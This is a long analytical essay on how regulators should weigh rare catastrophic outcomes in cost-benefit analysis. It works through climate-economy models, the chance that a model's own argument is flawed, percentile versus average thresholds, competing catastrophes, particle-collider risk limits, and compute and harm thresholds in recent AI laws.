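### Extreme compared with what?

An input is extreme only in relation to some ordinary value, and the ordinary value may be a guess. Ackerman and colleagues know of no empirical support for DICE's type of loss function, even at temperatures the world has already experienced, and they find no clear explanation for its exponent of 2. An exponent of 4 therefore departs from a convention rather than a measurement. An analyst who took 4 as the ordinary value would need only a fairly high climate sensitivity to make consumption fall below its starting level.

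The premise that the result needs several extreme inputs also applies more to the forecast of a collapse than to the recommended policy. In DICE, that policy became stricter when either input rose alone. Dietz and Stern kept a high discount rate on future well-being and still got strong emission controls from the model, so their result doesn't depend on unusual concern for later generations.

A model may also have many combinations of extreme inputs that could cause a disaster. For example, it might have 20 separate pairs of independent inputs, any of which could cause a disaster when both inputs exceed their 95th percentiles. The chance of this is 1 in 400 for each pair, but 4.9% for at least one of the 20. A regulator who dismissed each pair as a 1-in-400 coincidence would overlook a risk of about 1 in 20.

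### A guessed probability

Ackerman and colleagues concede that if they trusted their distributions, the average result would be what mattered, and the disasters would be "just an improbable oddity". But they don't trust their distributions. Climate sensitivity has a large research literature, whereas they accept "arbitrary" and "fact-free" as fair descriptions of their distribution for the damage exponent.

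The table shows how much that distribution affects the calculated chance that the exponent exceeds 4 while climate sensitivity exceeds 6 °C. With both inputs that high, a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually destroy more than three quarters of output. Every row treats the two inputs as independent and uses Ackerman's curve for climate sensitivity, which gives an 8.6% chance of a value above 6 °C.

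| Distribution of the damage exponent | Chance that it exceeds 4 | Chance of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review: triangular from 1 to 3, peak at 1.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Dietz: lognormal, 10% chance of exceeding 3 | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Ackerman: triangular from 1 to 5, peak at 2 | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Every value from 1 to 5 equally likely | 25% | 2.1% |

The four distributions give probabilities from zero to about 1 in 50, and there is almost no evidence for choosing among them, so a small probability calculated from any one of them is a guess. Weighting the four equally gives 0.75%, mostly because of the last row. The lack of evidence also prevents anyone from showing that the probability is high.

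More data would be of limited help, because even 100 independent observations would have a 37% chance of including none beyond the 99th percentile.

### How much of the expected loss comes from the rare case?

Even if the regulator knew that the combination had a probability of 0.25%, its share of the expected loss would still depend on the size of the loss it causes.

| Case | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
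|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs extreme | 0.25% | $400 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Everything else | 99.75% | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

The rare case accounts for two thirds of the expected loss. If its loss were $20 trillion, it would account for 9%. At this probability, it accounts for more than half whenever its loss exceeds 399 times the ordinary loss. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes this as a race in the tail between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages grow.

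Rare cases can account for much of an average even without a fat tail or a second extreme input. Quiggin (2017), in *The importance of ‘extremely unlikely’ events*, gives climate sensitivity a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 °C and a 10% chance of exceeding 6 °C, and excludes the most extreme values. Quiggin assumes that greenhouse gases stabilize at 450 parts per million and that losses grow as the 2.5th power of warming beyond 1 °C. The best carbon price averages $116 a ton but is only about $40 at the median sensitivity. The highest tenth of sensitivities accounts for nearly half of that average.

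In Quiggin's calculation, a high climate sensitivity alone raises the result through three effects that multiply. An extra ton of carbon dioxide causes more warming, each further degree does more harm because the planet is already hot, and people made poorer by the damage value lost income more. When greenhouse gases settle at 550 parts per million instead, the top 5% of sensitivities accounts for 88% of the price, but Quiggin warns that this figure comes from pushing the model beyond its range and is not an estimate.

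Quiggin also objects to the language scientists use for such cases. The IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. An American's average risk of dying in a given year is about 1%, yet nobody thinks people should ignore the risk of death when deciding whether to smoke.

Rare cases don't always dominate the result. In Ackerman's DICE runs, the disasters barely moved the averages. A regulator therefore has to calculate the recommendation both with and without the rare cases. Leaving them out can give the wrong policy even without the strong tail dominance of the dismal theorem. Nordhaus also describes weak tail dominance, in which rare events change the answer substantially but the answer still converges.

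Leaving catastrophes out of an analysis of climate policy could decide whether it supports stringent emission cuts. *Incorporating Catastrophic Climate Change into Policy Analysis* (2014), a paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, quotes the economist Robert Pindyck's view that any economic case for such cuts must rest on a possible catastrophe. Dietz and Stern's results suggest that he overstates this, since damage to economic growth nearly doubled or tripled the carbon price without a catastrophe. But a regulator who agrees with Pindyck can't exclude catastrophes and then treat the resulting low tax as a finding.

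### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these probabilities assume that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives only the chance on the condition that its own argument holds. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million, its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is.

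| State of the argument | Chance of that state | Chance of catastrophe in that state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 99.9% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 in a million |

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, and about 91% of it comes from the possible flaw. If better modelling cut the model's own estimate to one in ten million, the total would fall by only 8%.

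A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also examine a safety argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, had a yearly risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%.

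The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence that such collisions are safe, when people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the accelerator started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit. So an argument can be flawed while its conclusion is true, and the result of the formula depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of this probability. It was 1% in the example above, but if it were one in a million, the possible flaw would add almost nothing to the estimated risk.

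One objection is that if an argument is flawed, the true risk could just as easily be lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Their reply doesn't extend to moderate probabilities. If a joint extreme has an estimated probability of 0.25%, the flaw in the table above would barely change the estimate. But a climate loss function is far more doubtful than most arguments in physics. If it had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of collapse in that case were 5%, the probability of collapse would rise from 0.25% to 0.73%.

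Varying a model's inputs won't reveal most flaws. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In Jones's AI model, 10 million Monte Carlo runs did not reveal an apparent error in how the model counts costs.

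A second, independent argument helps much more. If two such arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in a million cases, and the total in the example falls back to about one in a million. Climate-economy models are rarely that independent. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the size of the possible catastrophe in PAGE came from Nordhaus's work, so PAGE and DICE could share the same mistake.

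### Will there be time to learn?

According to Reason, Nordhaus argues that people could correct course later because they would notice if temperatures began to climb quickly. They could then cut emissions, adopt low-carbon technology or even cool the planet artificially. In a particle-physics disaster, by contrast, they would have about a microsecond to revise their views. The climate researcher James Annan adds that climate sensitivity may be a fixed number that scientists can gradually estimate more precisely, which would make research a better investment than very large emission cuts.

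Waiting for better information can greatly reduce the average cost. Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of being severe and causing a $100 billion loss, all of which a $4 billion measure would prevent. Acting now costs $4 billion, while never acting costs $5 billion on average. Waiting to learn whether the hazard is severe, and acting only if it is, costs an average of $0.2 billion if late action still prevents the whole loss, or $2.7 billion if it prevents half. Acting now is better only if late action would prevent less than 24% of the loss.

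But if the measure costs $1 billion instead of $4 billion, acting now is better unless late action would prevent at least 81% of the loss. The prospect of learning is thus a good reason to delay measures only when they are expensive. The example also assumes that the warning always comes.

Weitzman accepts that waiting would be sensible for pollutants such as ozone and sulfur dioxide, which soon leave the air. Carbon dioxide stays for centuries, and he calls relying on a later correction "an article of faith". When he wrote in 2009, nobody knew how to remove the gas on a large scale, and he thought artificial cooling carried extreme risks of its own.

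The warning may also come slowly. Weitzman notes that the higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach a given share of its final warming. The table shows this for a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. The calculation uses DICE's default heat capacity and an extra 3.7 watts of trapped energy per square meter, and leaves out the deep ocean.

| Years after the doubling | Warming if sensitivity is 3 °C | Warming if sensitivity is 6 °C |
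|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 50 | 2.0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 100 | 2.7 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 200 | 3.0 °C | 5.3 °C |

In the table, the two worlds differ by only about 0.1 °C after 20 years, which ordinary year-to-year variation could hide, so a dangerously high sensitivity may not be apparent at first. At half the heat capacity, which fits observations better, the same differences would appear in half the time. Scientists may also learn the sensitivity sooner than this because they have other evidence besides temperature records.

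Learning is useful only if people can still act on what they learn. Quiggin calculates that if climate sensitivity is high enough, meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goal would require less carbon dioxide in the air than there already was when he wrote. People would have to remove the gas, and every removal method he lists has serious problems. He concludes that early information and flexibility are both very valuable. Flexibility includes paying to develop technologies that the world may never need, and a moderate carbon tax alone is unlikely to bring about that development.

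Nordhaus emphasizes that uncertainty strengthens the case for acting now, according to a review of his book *The Climate Casino* in The New York Review of Books. He doesn't treat the prospect of learning more as a reason to do nothing. He and Weitzman disagree largely about how much to do before the uncertainty narrows.

### Catastrophes on the other side

A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and let every conceivable disaster decide policy. Nordhaus's list of possible civilization-ending events includes biotechnology, nuclear proliferation, rogue weeds, alien invaders and enslavement by robots. He argues that if the mere possibility of each one justified unlimited spending, people would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman replies that only about half a dozen hazards combine a catastrophic impact with a probability worth worrying about. Each may deserve its own rough estimate,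 and the others are no reason to ignore climate change. This is a good answer for hazards whose probability can be at least roughly estimated, but it doesn't support basing policy on mere possibility.

Protective measures may have catastrophic tails too. Ronald Bailey asks in his Reason article why nobody has analyzed the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilization. The economist Bryan Caplan endorses this challenge and sees no way to avoid it in *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, a post on the blog Bet On It.

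Suppose a measure that costs C lowers the probability of one catastrophe by a but raises the probability of another, equally bad one by b. If each would cause a loss of L, the net benefit is

(a − b)L − C.

Let L be $1,000 trillion and a be 1 in 10,000. An analyst who counts only the first catastrophe finds a benefit of $100 billion before costs. If b is 1 in 20,000, the true figure is $50 billion, and if b is 1 in 5,000, the measure does $100 billion of harm. A larger L increases the size of the benefit or harm but can't turn a harmful measure into a useful one. When L is enormous, the decision depends almost entirely on whether a or b is larger.

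This matters most for drastic measures. At the highest values of both inputs in Ackerman's grid, the optimal policy in DICE is to end all carbon emissions within the first decade. The estimated cost of ending them immediately is about 5.2% of world output. But DICE cannot represent a famine or a war that such an abrupt change might cause, so the estimate leaves out the worst possible consequences of the policy.

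Ord and colleagues face a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel. A regulator can likewise ask for a mechanism by which warming, or the policy against it, could cause a catastrophe. Warming has known mechanisms, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Government policy does too, since forced collectivization caused famines that killed millions in the 20th century. It is much harder to describe how a carbon tax of a few dollars a ton could lead to anything comparable. Bailey's challenge is therefore a strong objection to sudden, irreversible measures and a weak one to modest measures. It also applies to inaction, because leaving emissions uncontrolled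 is a government policy too.

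## How should an uncertain result set a regulatory threshold?

A regulator who keeps joint extremes in the analysis still has to turn a wide spread of results into one decision. An invented example shows how much the method matters. A measure costs $10 billion a year and eliminates the risk of a certain catastrophe. The yearly probability of the catastrophe is uncertain and lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a log standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a 90% range of about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 850. The loss is also lognormal, with a median of $10 trillion and a log standard deviation of 1, which gives a 90% range of $1.9 trillion to $52 trillion.

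Each possible pair of values gives an expected loss per year, p × L. The average over all pairs is

E[pL] = m_p m_L exp[(σ_p² + σ_L² + 2ρσ_pσ_L)/2],

where m_p and m_L are the medians, σ_p and σ_L are the log standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two logarithms. The table gives this average and some other summaries of the same two distributions.

| Summary | Expected loss per year | Worth $10 billion? |
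|---|---|---|
| Both inputs at their medians | $1 billion | no |
| Average, log correlation of −0.5 | $2.4 billion | no |
| Average, independent inputs | $5.1 billion | no |
| Average, log correlation of 0.5 | $10.75 billion | yes |
| 95th percentile, independent inputs | $19.4 billion | yes |
| 95th percentile, log correlation of 0.5 | $36 billion | yes |
| Each input at its own 95th percentile | $61 billion | yes |

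Every row uses the same evidence about each input taken separately. If an analyst reports averages, the measure passes when the assumed correlation is above 0.45, but hardly anyone could say whether the true correlation is 0.3 or 0.6. The result also depends on the upper limit on the loss. With a correlation of 0.5, treating every loss above $100 trillion as $100 trillion lowers the average from $10.75 billion to $9.5 billion, and the measure fails again.

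### The average and the upper percentile

The average is the natural choice for a society that can easily afford the measure. The benefit of removing a risk is proportional to p × L, so over many such decisions the averages add up to the total harm prevented. The median doesn't reflect how bad the cases in the upper half are, which makes it too low by a factor of five here.

If the 95th percentile is $19.4 billion, there is a 5% chance that the true expected loss is higher, but that doesn't mean the protection is worth $19.4 billion. The 95th percentile is the best estimate to act on only if each dollar of underestimation is 19 times as bad as each dollar of overestimation. A regulator might have reasons for that ratio, and it would be better to state them than to leave them implicit in the choice of percentile.

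Regulators often choose how strict a rule should be, and the same summaries then give a range of limits. Suppose removing a share r of the risk costs 10r² billion dollars a year. Removing all of it still costs $10 billion, but the first steps are cheap. The best share to remove is the expected annual loss divided by $20 billion.

| Summary used | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|
| Both inputs at their medians | 5% |
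| Average, independent inputs | 25% |
| Average, log correlation of 0.5 | 54% |
| 95th percentile, independent inputs | 97% |

If the inputs are independent, removing a quarter of the risk costs about $0.64 billion a year and prevents an average loss of $1.29 billion, so this weaker measure is worth its cost even though the full measure was not. A regulator who instead set the limit at the 95th percentile would spend $9.4 billion to prevent $4.9 billion in losses.

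### The dispute over stacked conservative inputs

American regulators have argued for decades about risk assessments, mostly of chemicals, that multiply several cautious values together. In the example, setting both inputs to their 95th percentiles gives $61 billion, which is the 98.9th percentile of the product and three times its 95th percentile.

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticized this practice mainly because it distorts priorities, since assessors know some hazards better than others and so exaggerate them by different amounts. Suppose everyone agrees that a second hazard has an expected loss of $8 billion a year. The first hazard's expected loss is lower, at $5.1 billion if the inputs are independent, but its 95th percentile is $19.4 billion. A regulator who ranks hazards by their 95th percentiles will therefore rank the first one higher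 and may spend a limited budget on the smaller danger, leaving people less safe overall. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to report expected risks and let officials decide how cautious to be.

David Burmaster and Robert Harris examined the size of the effect in a 1993 paper on Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They compared the government's recommended point estimates with simulations in which the inputs varied, and found that the recommended values put the estimated risk well beyond the 95th percentile of the simulated results.

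Adam Finkel's *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) had already disputed the general charge that risk assessment is too cautious. Finkel argued that critics noticed the cautious assumptions but overlooked the incautious ones, such as ignoring how much people differ in their susceptibility to a chemical. He also objected to measuring caution against the median. The example supports that objection, because the 95th percentile is 19 times the median but less than 4 times the average, which is at the 82nd percentile. If a lognormal result has a log standard deviation above 3.29, its average is higher than its 95th percentile, so a regulator who used that percentile would be less cautious than one who used the average.

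Finkel's point about differences in exposure applies poorly to catastrophes. People near a waste site drink different amounts of water, and a high estimate protects those who drink the most. The probability of a global catastrophe in a given year is the same for everybody, so there is no more exposed minority for an upper percentile to protect. The argument about priorities still applies, because using an upper percentile gives a hazard a larger budget when less is known about it.

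### Break-even analysis

A regulator can also start from the break-even probability, which here is the measure's cost divided by the loss. At the median loss of $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the median probability, so the measure appears to clearly fail a cost-benefit test.

| Loss assumed | Break-even probability | Chance that the true probability is higher |
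|---|---|---|
| Median, $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| Average, $16.5 trillion | 1 in 1,650 | 11% |
| 95th percentile, $52 trillion | 1 in 5,180 | 33% |

The last column is easy to misread, because even a 6% chance of exceeding the break-even point can justify a measure if the probability might exceed it by a lot. The break-even point should be compared with the average probability, which is 1 in 3,250 here. If the inputs are independent, the measure needs an average of at least 1 in 1,650, so it fails by a factor of about two.

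When the catastrophe's probability and loss are correlated, the calculation should use the average loss weighted by probability. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, more probable versions of the catastrophe tend to be larger, and this average is $34.9 trillion. The break-even probability falls to 1 in 3,490, and the measure narrowly passes.

Regulators who use break-even analysis still have to judge the probability of a catastrophe, but only whether it exceeds the level at which a measure's benefits equal its costs. The method is most useful when that level is very low or very high. If a measure is worth its cost even at a probability of one in a billion, or only at one in three or higher, nobody needs a careful estimate.

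### A limit as insurance

The average doesn't account for risk aversion, which is why people pay more for insurance than their average loss. Weitzman applied the same reasoning to climate targets, treating a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations as insurance against the worst temperatures.

The effect of such a limit can be estimated from his figures for climate sensitivity, which are a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. The calculation fits a power law to those two points, then multiplies sensitivity by the number of doublings of carbon dioxide above the pre-industrial 280 parts per million to get eventual warming.

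| Limit, parts per million | Warming if sensitivity is 3 °C | Chance of more than 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 4.0 °C | 3.5% |
| 560 | 3.0 °C | 1% |
| 450 | 2.1 °C | 0.2% |

Lowering the limit from 700 to 450 roughly halves the warming in the ordinary case and cuts the chance of the extreme case, 10 °C, by about 95%. Whether those benefits justify the cost depends on how bad 10 °C of warming would be, so the choice of limit still depends on the loss function.

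The same difficulty arises with the invented measure. The example assumes world consumption of $100 trillion a year, a risk aversion of 2 and independent inputs. If the model caps losses at 90% of consumption, people would pay about $11.5 billion a year to remove the risk, compared with an average loss of $4.9 billion under the same cap, so the measure passes. If the cap is 80%, they would pay only about $9.1 billion, and it fails. Insurance is a sound reason to pay more than the average loss, but how much more depends on the largest loss the modeller allows.

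### Choosing without a probability

Some analysts would rather not average over guessed probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, a September 2022 post, proposes new White House guidance for outcomes whose likelihood nobody can quantify with confidence. An agency would have to disclose that uncertainty, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarize the credible evidence and evaluate the possible effects by accepted methods. The guidance would cover low-probability catastrophes if the analysis has credible scientific support and isn't pure conjecture. At a minimum, the agency would describe alternative scenarios.

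The proposed text lists three techniques for choosing between policies once the scenarios exist. Under α-maxmin, the regulator gives a weight of α to a policy's worst result and 1 − α to its best. Under robust decision making, the regulator looks for a policy that performs acceptably across many scenarios, often by comparing regrets. A policy's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any policy could have achieved. A safe minimum standard protects something irreplaceable unless the cost becomes unacceptable.

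The first two rules can be applied to the $10 billion measure using two scenarios, in which the average loss is $2.4 billion (a correlation of −0.5) and $10.75 billion (a correlation of 0.5). A regulator who looks only at the worst case should adopt the measure, because its $10 billion cost is below the $10.75 billion loss. Under α-maxmin, adoption requires an α above 0.91, which is close to complete pessimism. Comparing regrets favors rejecting the measure, because wrongly adopting it would cost $7.6 billion a year, while wrongly rejecting it would cost $0.75 billion.

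The rules that avoid probabilities can therefore conflict as sharply as the mean and the 95th percentile do. Their results also depend on which scenarios the analyst includes. Adding a scenario with an average loss of $20 billion would raise the largest regret from rejection to $10 billion and reverse the recommendation.

They work better when the measure is adjustable. With the rising cost curve used earlier, removing a third of the risk is at most about $0.46 billion a year worse than the best choice in either of the two original scenarios. Removing all of it could be $7.7 billion worse, and removing none $2.9 billion worse. A moderate limit is attractive here because making it somewhat too strict or too loose costs little. That wouldn't be true if partial protection achieved nothing.

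### When several catastrophes compete

These rules apply to one catastrophe at a time. Martin and Pindyck show why that is misleading when the measures to avert catastrophes are large. In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each halves consumption. With a risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, society would sacrifice 40% of its consumption, both now and at that date, to avert either one. Averting each costs 35%, so each measure passes on its own.

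Society should nevertheless avert only one. It would give up 60%, not 80%, to avert both. Once it has paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what is left, less than the 35% it costs.

But the other catastrophe also raises the amount people would pay to avert the first. They would pay 33% if the first were the only threat, but 40% with a second in the background, because they expect to be poorer and each remaining dollar matters more. An analyst who studies climate change alone can therefore undervalue a policy's benefit and also overlook the competition for resources.

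The full model has catastrophes that arrive at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck express the cost and benefit of averting each one in units of well-being, K and B, and show that society should choose the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s).

They apply this to rough estimates for seven hazards.

| Catastrophe | B and K, risk aversion 2 | Avert? | B and K, risk aversion 4 | Avert? |
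|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 0.189, 0.020 | yes | 2.030, 0.062 | yes |
| Climate | 0.050, 0.042 | no | 0.812, 0.130 | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.095, 0.031 | yes | 0.580, 0.096 | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.049, 0.031 | yes | 0.280, 0.096 | no |
| Floods | 0.065, 0.020 | yes | 0.356, 0.062 | yes |
| Storms | 0.053, 0.020 | yes | 0.293, 0.062 | no |
| Earthquakes | 0.011, 0.010 | no | 0.063, 0.031 | no |

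Every benefit in the table exceeds its cost. At a risk aversion of 2, averting a climate catastrophe has a benefit of 0.050 and a cost of 0.042. But once society has dealt with the five hazards marked "yes", the benefit has to be divided by about 1.45, which reduces it to 0.034, less than the cost.

At a risk aversion of 4, the climate measure becomes one of the best, while bioterrorism and storms drop out. Climate catastrophes are rare but severe in these estimates, and higher risk aversion gives severe losses far more weight. The distribution Martin and Pindyck assume for climate losses would make the expected harm infinite at a risk aversion of 5, so the entry of 0.812 is close to the point where the calculation breaks down. They call their numbers speculative and largely illustrative, so the results don't establish that climate policy fails a test.

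Starting with the best measure and working down the list doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could avert only one, it should choose that one, but the best plan is to avert the other two and not the first.

The interaction between measures is negligible at the scale of an ordinary regulation. A measure costing $10 billion takes about a hundredth of a percent of world consumption. The interaction starts to matter when many such measures add up to several percent, or when one program is huge. Jones's model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, which is enough to change the value of everything else a government might buy.

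### Limits on risk that ignore the cost

A regulator might declare some probability acceptable without comparing it with cost. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly did this before the first atomic bomb tests, deciding to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* repeats the story and finds no calculation that could have produced such a figure.

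Kent proposes that when the only reassurance about a particle collider is an upper bound on its risk, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high, even though it may be zero. Physicists put the yearly risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below 2 in a billion and called this a safe limit. Over ten years, that limit allows a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, which Kent multiplies by a population of 6 billion to get an expected 120 deaths. He argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad.

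He derives a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Scaling from 5 deaths to 6 billion gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year. If future generations count equally, and humanity might otherwise survive for a billion years at about its present size, the loss is 10^17 lives and the limit is about 10^−22 a year. He wants the actual risk to be far below these limits.

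A cost-benefit test could allow a much higher risk than Kent's limit of 10^−15 a year. At $14.2 million a life, killing 6 billion people is a loss of about $85 quadrillion, so a risk at Kent's limit has an expected cost of $85 a year. If the collider's research were worth $1 billion a year, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 85 million a year, more than ten million times Kent's limit. A risk at the physicists' own bound of 2 in a billion a year would also pass, since the expected annual loss of 12 lives, or $170 million, is well below the $1 billion benefit.

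Many people would still reject that verdict, and Kent's example of 120 certain deaths shows why. A research laboratory that killed 12 bystanders a year would lose its license, however valuable its discoveries were.

Kent's scaling step is open to challenge, however. The British limit protects the most exposed individuals and doesn't tighten in proportion to the number of people at risk, so Kent has extended the existing policy rather than simply applied it. Without scaling, the limit would allow the collider a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the Earth. That seems absurd, which is a good argument for counting the number of deaths.

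He also responds to the complaint that such strict limits would halt human activity. Where a specific mechanism is in question, he expects that further theory and cautious preliminary experiments could often reduce the bound by many orders of magnitude, and he would reconsider the policy if real cases showed otherwise. A different objection is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the ones people already face. But people can't decline the estimated chance of about 1 in 100 million a year that a 10-kilometer asteroid will hit the Earth, and that chance doesn't reduce the expected harm from an avoidable risk of the same size.

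### What American regulators do

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its safety goals on that kind of comparison. Its 1986 policy statement says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death for an average person living near a plant, and it sets a matching goal for cancer deaths. At the accident rates of the time, the limit for prompt deaths was about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission chose 0.1% because it judged that people would regard the added risk as insignificant. It did not calculate the point at which more safety would cost more than it was worth.

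Unlike many agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission specified which summary of an uncertain risk to use. Analysts compare the mean estimate with the commission's safety goals, so even unlikely high values count, weighted by their probability. The goals limit the risk to an individual, so they treat an accident that kills ten people the same as one that kills ten thousand if each person's risk is the same. They are a policy statement, so a plant that misses them hasn't violated a regulation. An executive order of May 2025 directed the commission to overhaul its regulations, including its approach to radiation limits, but did not itself withdraw the goals.

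Regulators explicitly used an upper percentile for the social cost of carbon. In 2010 a federal working group ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with many draws of climate sensitivity and other inputs, and published four values for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year. Three were averages at different discount rates: $5, $21 and $35. The fourth, $65, was the 95th percentile at a 3% discount rate, about three times the $21 average at the same rate, and was meant to represent unexpectedly severe warming. Agencies could check whether the higher value changed whether a rule passed a cost-benefit test, but the group gave no principle for deciding when to use the percentile instead of an average.

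The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 update had a central value of $190 a ton. Its main figures were three averages and did not include a 95th percentile. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. Under guidance issued that May, agencies were to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly requires it.

The general instructions for regulatory analysis are in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in 2003. That version calls for a formal probability analysis of rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, which would include the invented measure. Where an agency can't quantify an important benefit, it recommends asking how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to break even. According to Legal Planet, the circular's advice on outcomes without reliable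 probabilities was vague and may have been out of date even in 2003.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie) describes the 2023 revision as the first since the original. A White House order of January 31, 2025 directed OMB to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February (White House, 2025; *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). Central review has also broadened to include independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out how these agencies must follow the order that governs regulatory planning and review.

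A cost-benefit analysis need not determine the legal limit. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards by criteria that Congress chose, without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. The agency's decision to stop valuing some health benefits, which appeared in a January 15, 2026 rule on gas turbines, therefore does not change the legal test. The agency will still report emission reductions, but it could have addressed the uncertainty by also publishing a range, or the value per life at which each rule breaks even.

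### Thresholds in AI law

New laws on AI also contain precise numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as evaluating it and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

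None of these figures appears to come from a cost-benefit model. The European Commission's 2021 proposal and its impact assessment predate the compute threshold, which negotiators added in 2023. The act treats computing power as a rough indicator of what a model can do. The two state laws contain no probability, compliance cost or reduction in risk from which anyone could derive their numbers. At $14.2 million a life, 50 deaths come to $710 million, so California's two measures of harm are roughly consistent, but that may be a coincidence, particularly as the law also counts serious injuries.

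These thresholds also differ from a limit on risk because they determine which developers must examine their models and report on them. Such a screen can be crude as long as the examination costs little compared with the losses it might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $20 million per model and removes a tenth of the risk. If the worst outcome is a $1 billion incident, the rule is worth its cost only if the incident has at least a 20% chance of happening. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is 1 in 50,000. The case for the screen therefore depends on losses far above those that the state laws use to define a catastrophe.

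In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct link between risk models and limits. Developers would describe the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with predetermined risk tolerances before certifying an AI model for release. Touzet and colleagues object that published estimates mostly measure an AI model's capabilities, which are an input to a risk model but don't give the probability or amount of harm. Computing power is an even less direct indicator of harm than capabilities are.

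Their survey of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They would like the same for AI, but today's systems are too opaque to support strong guarantees, so they call for research into provably safe systems. They deliberately leave policymakers to set the tolerance levels.

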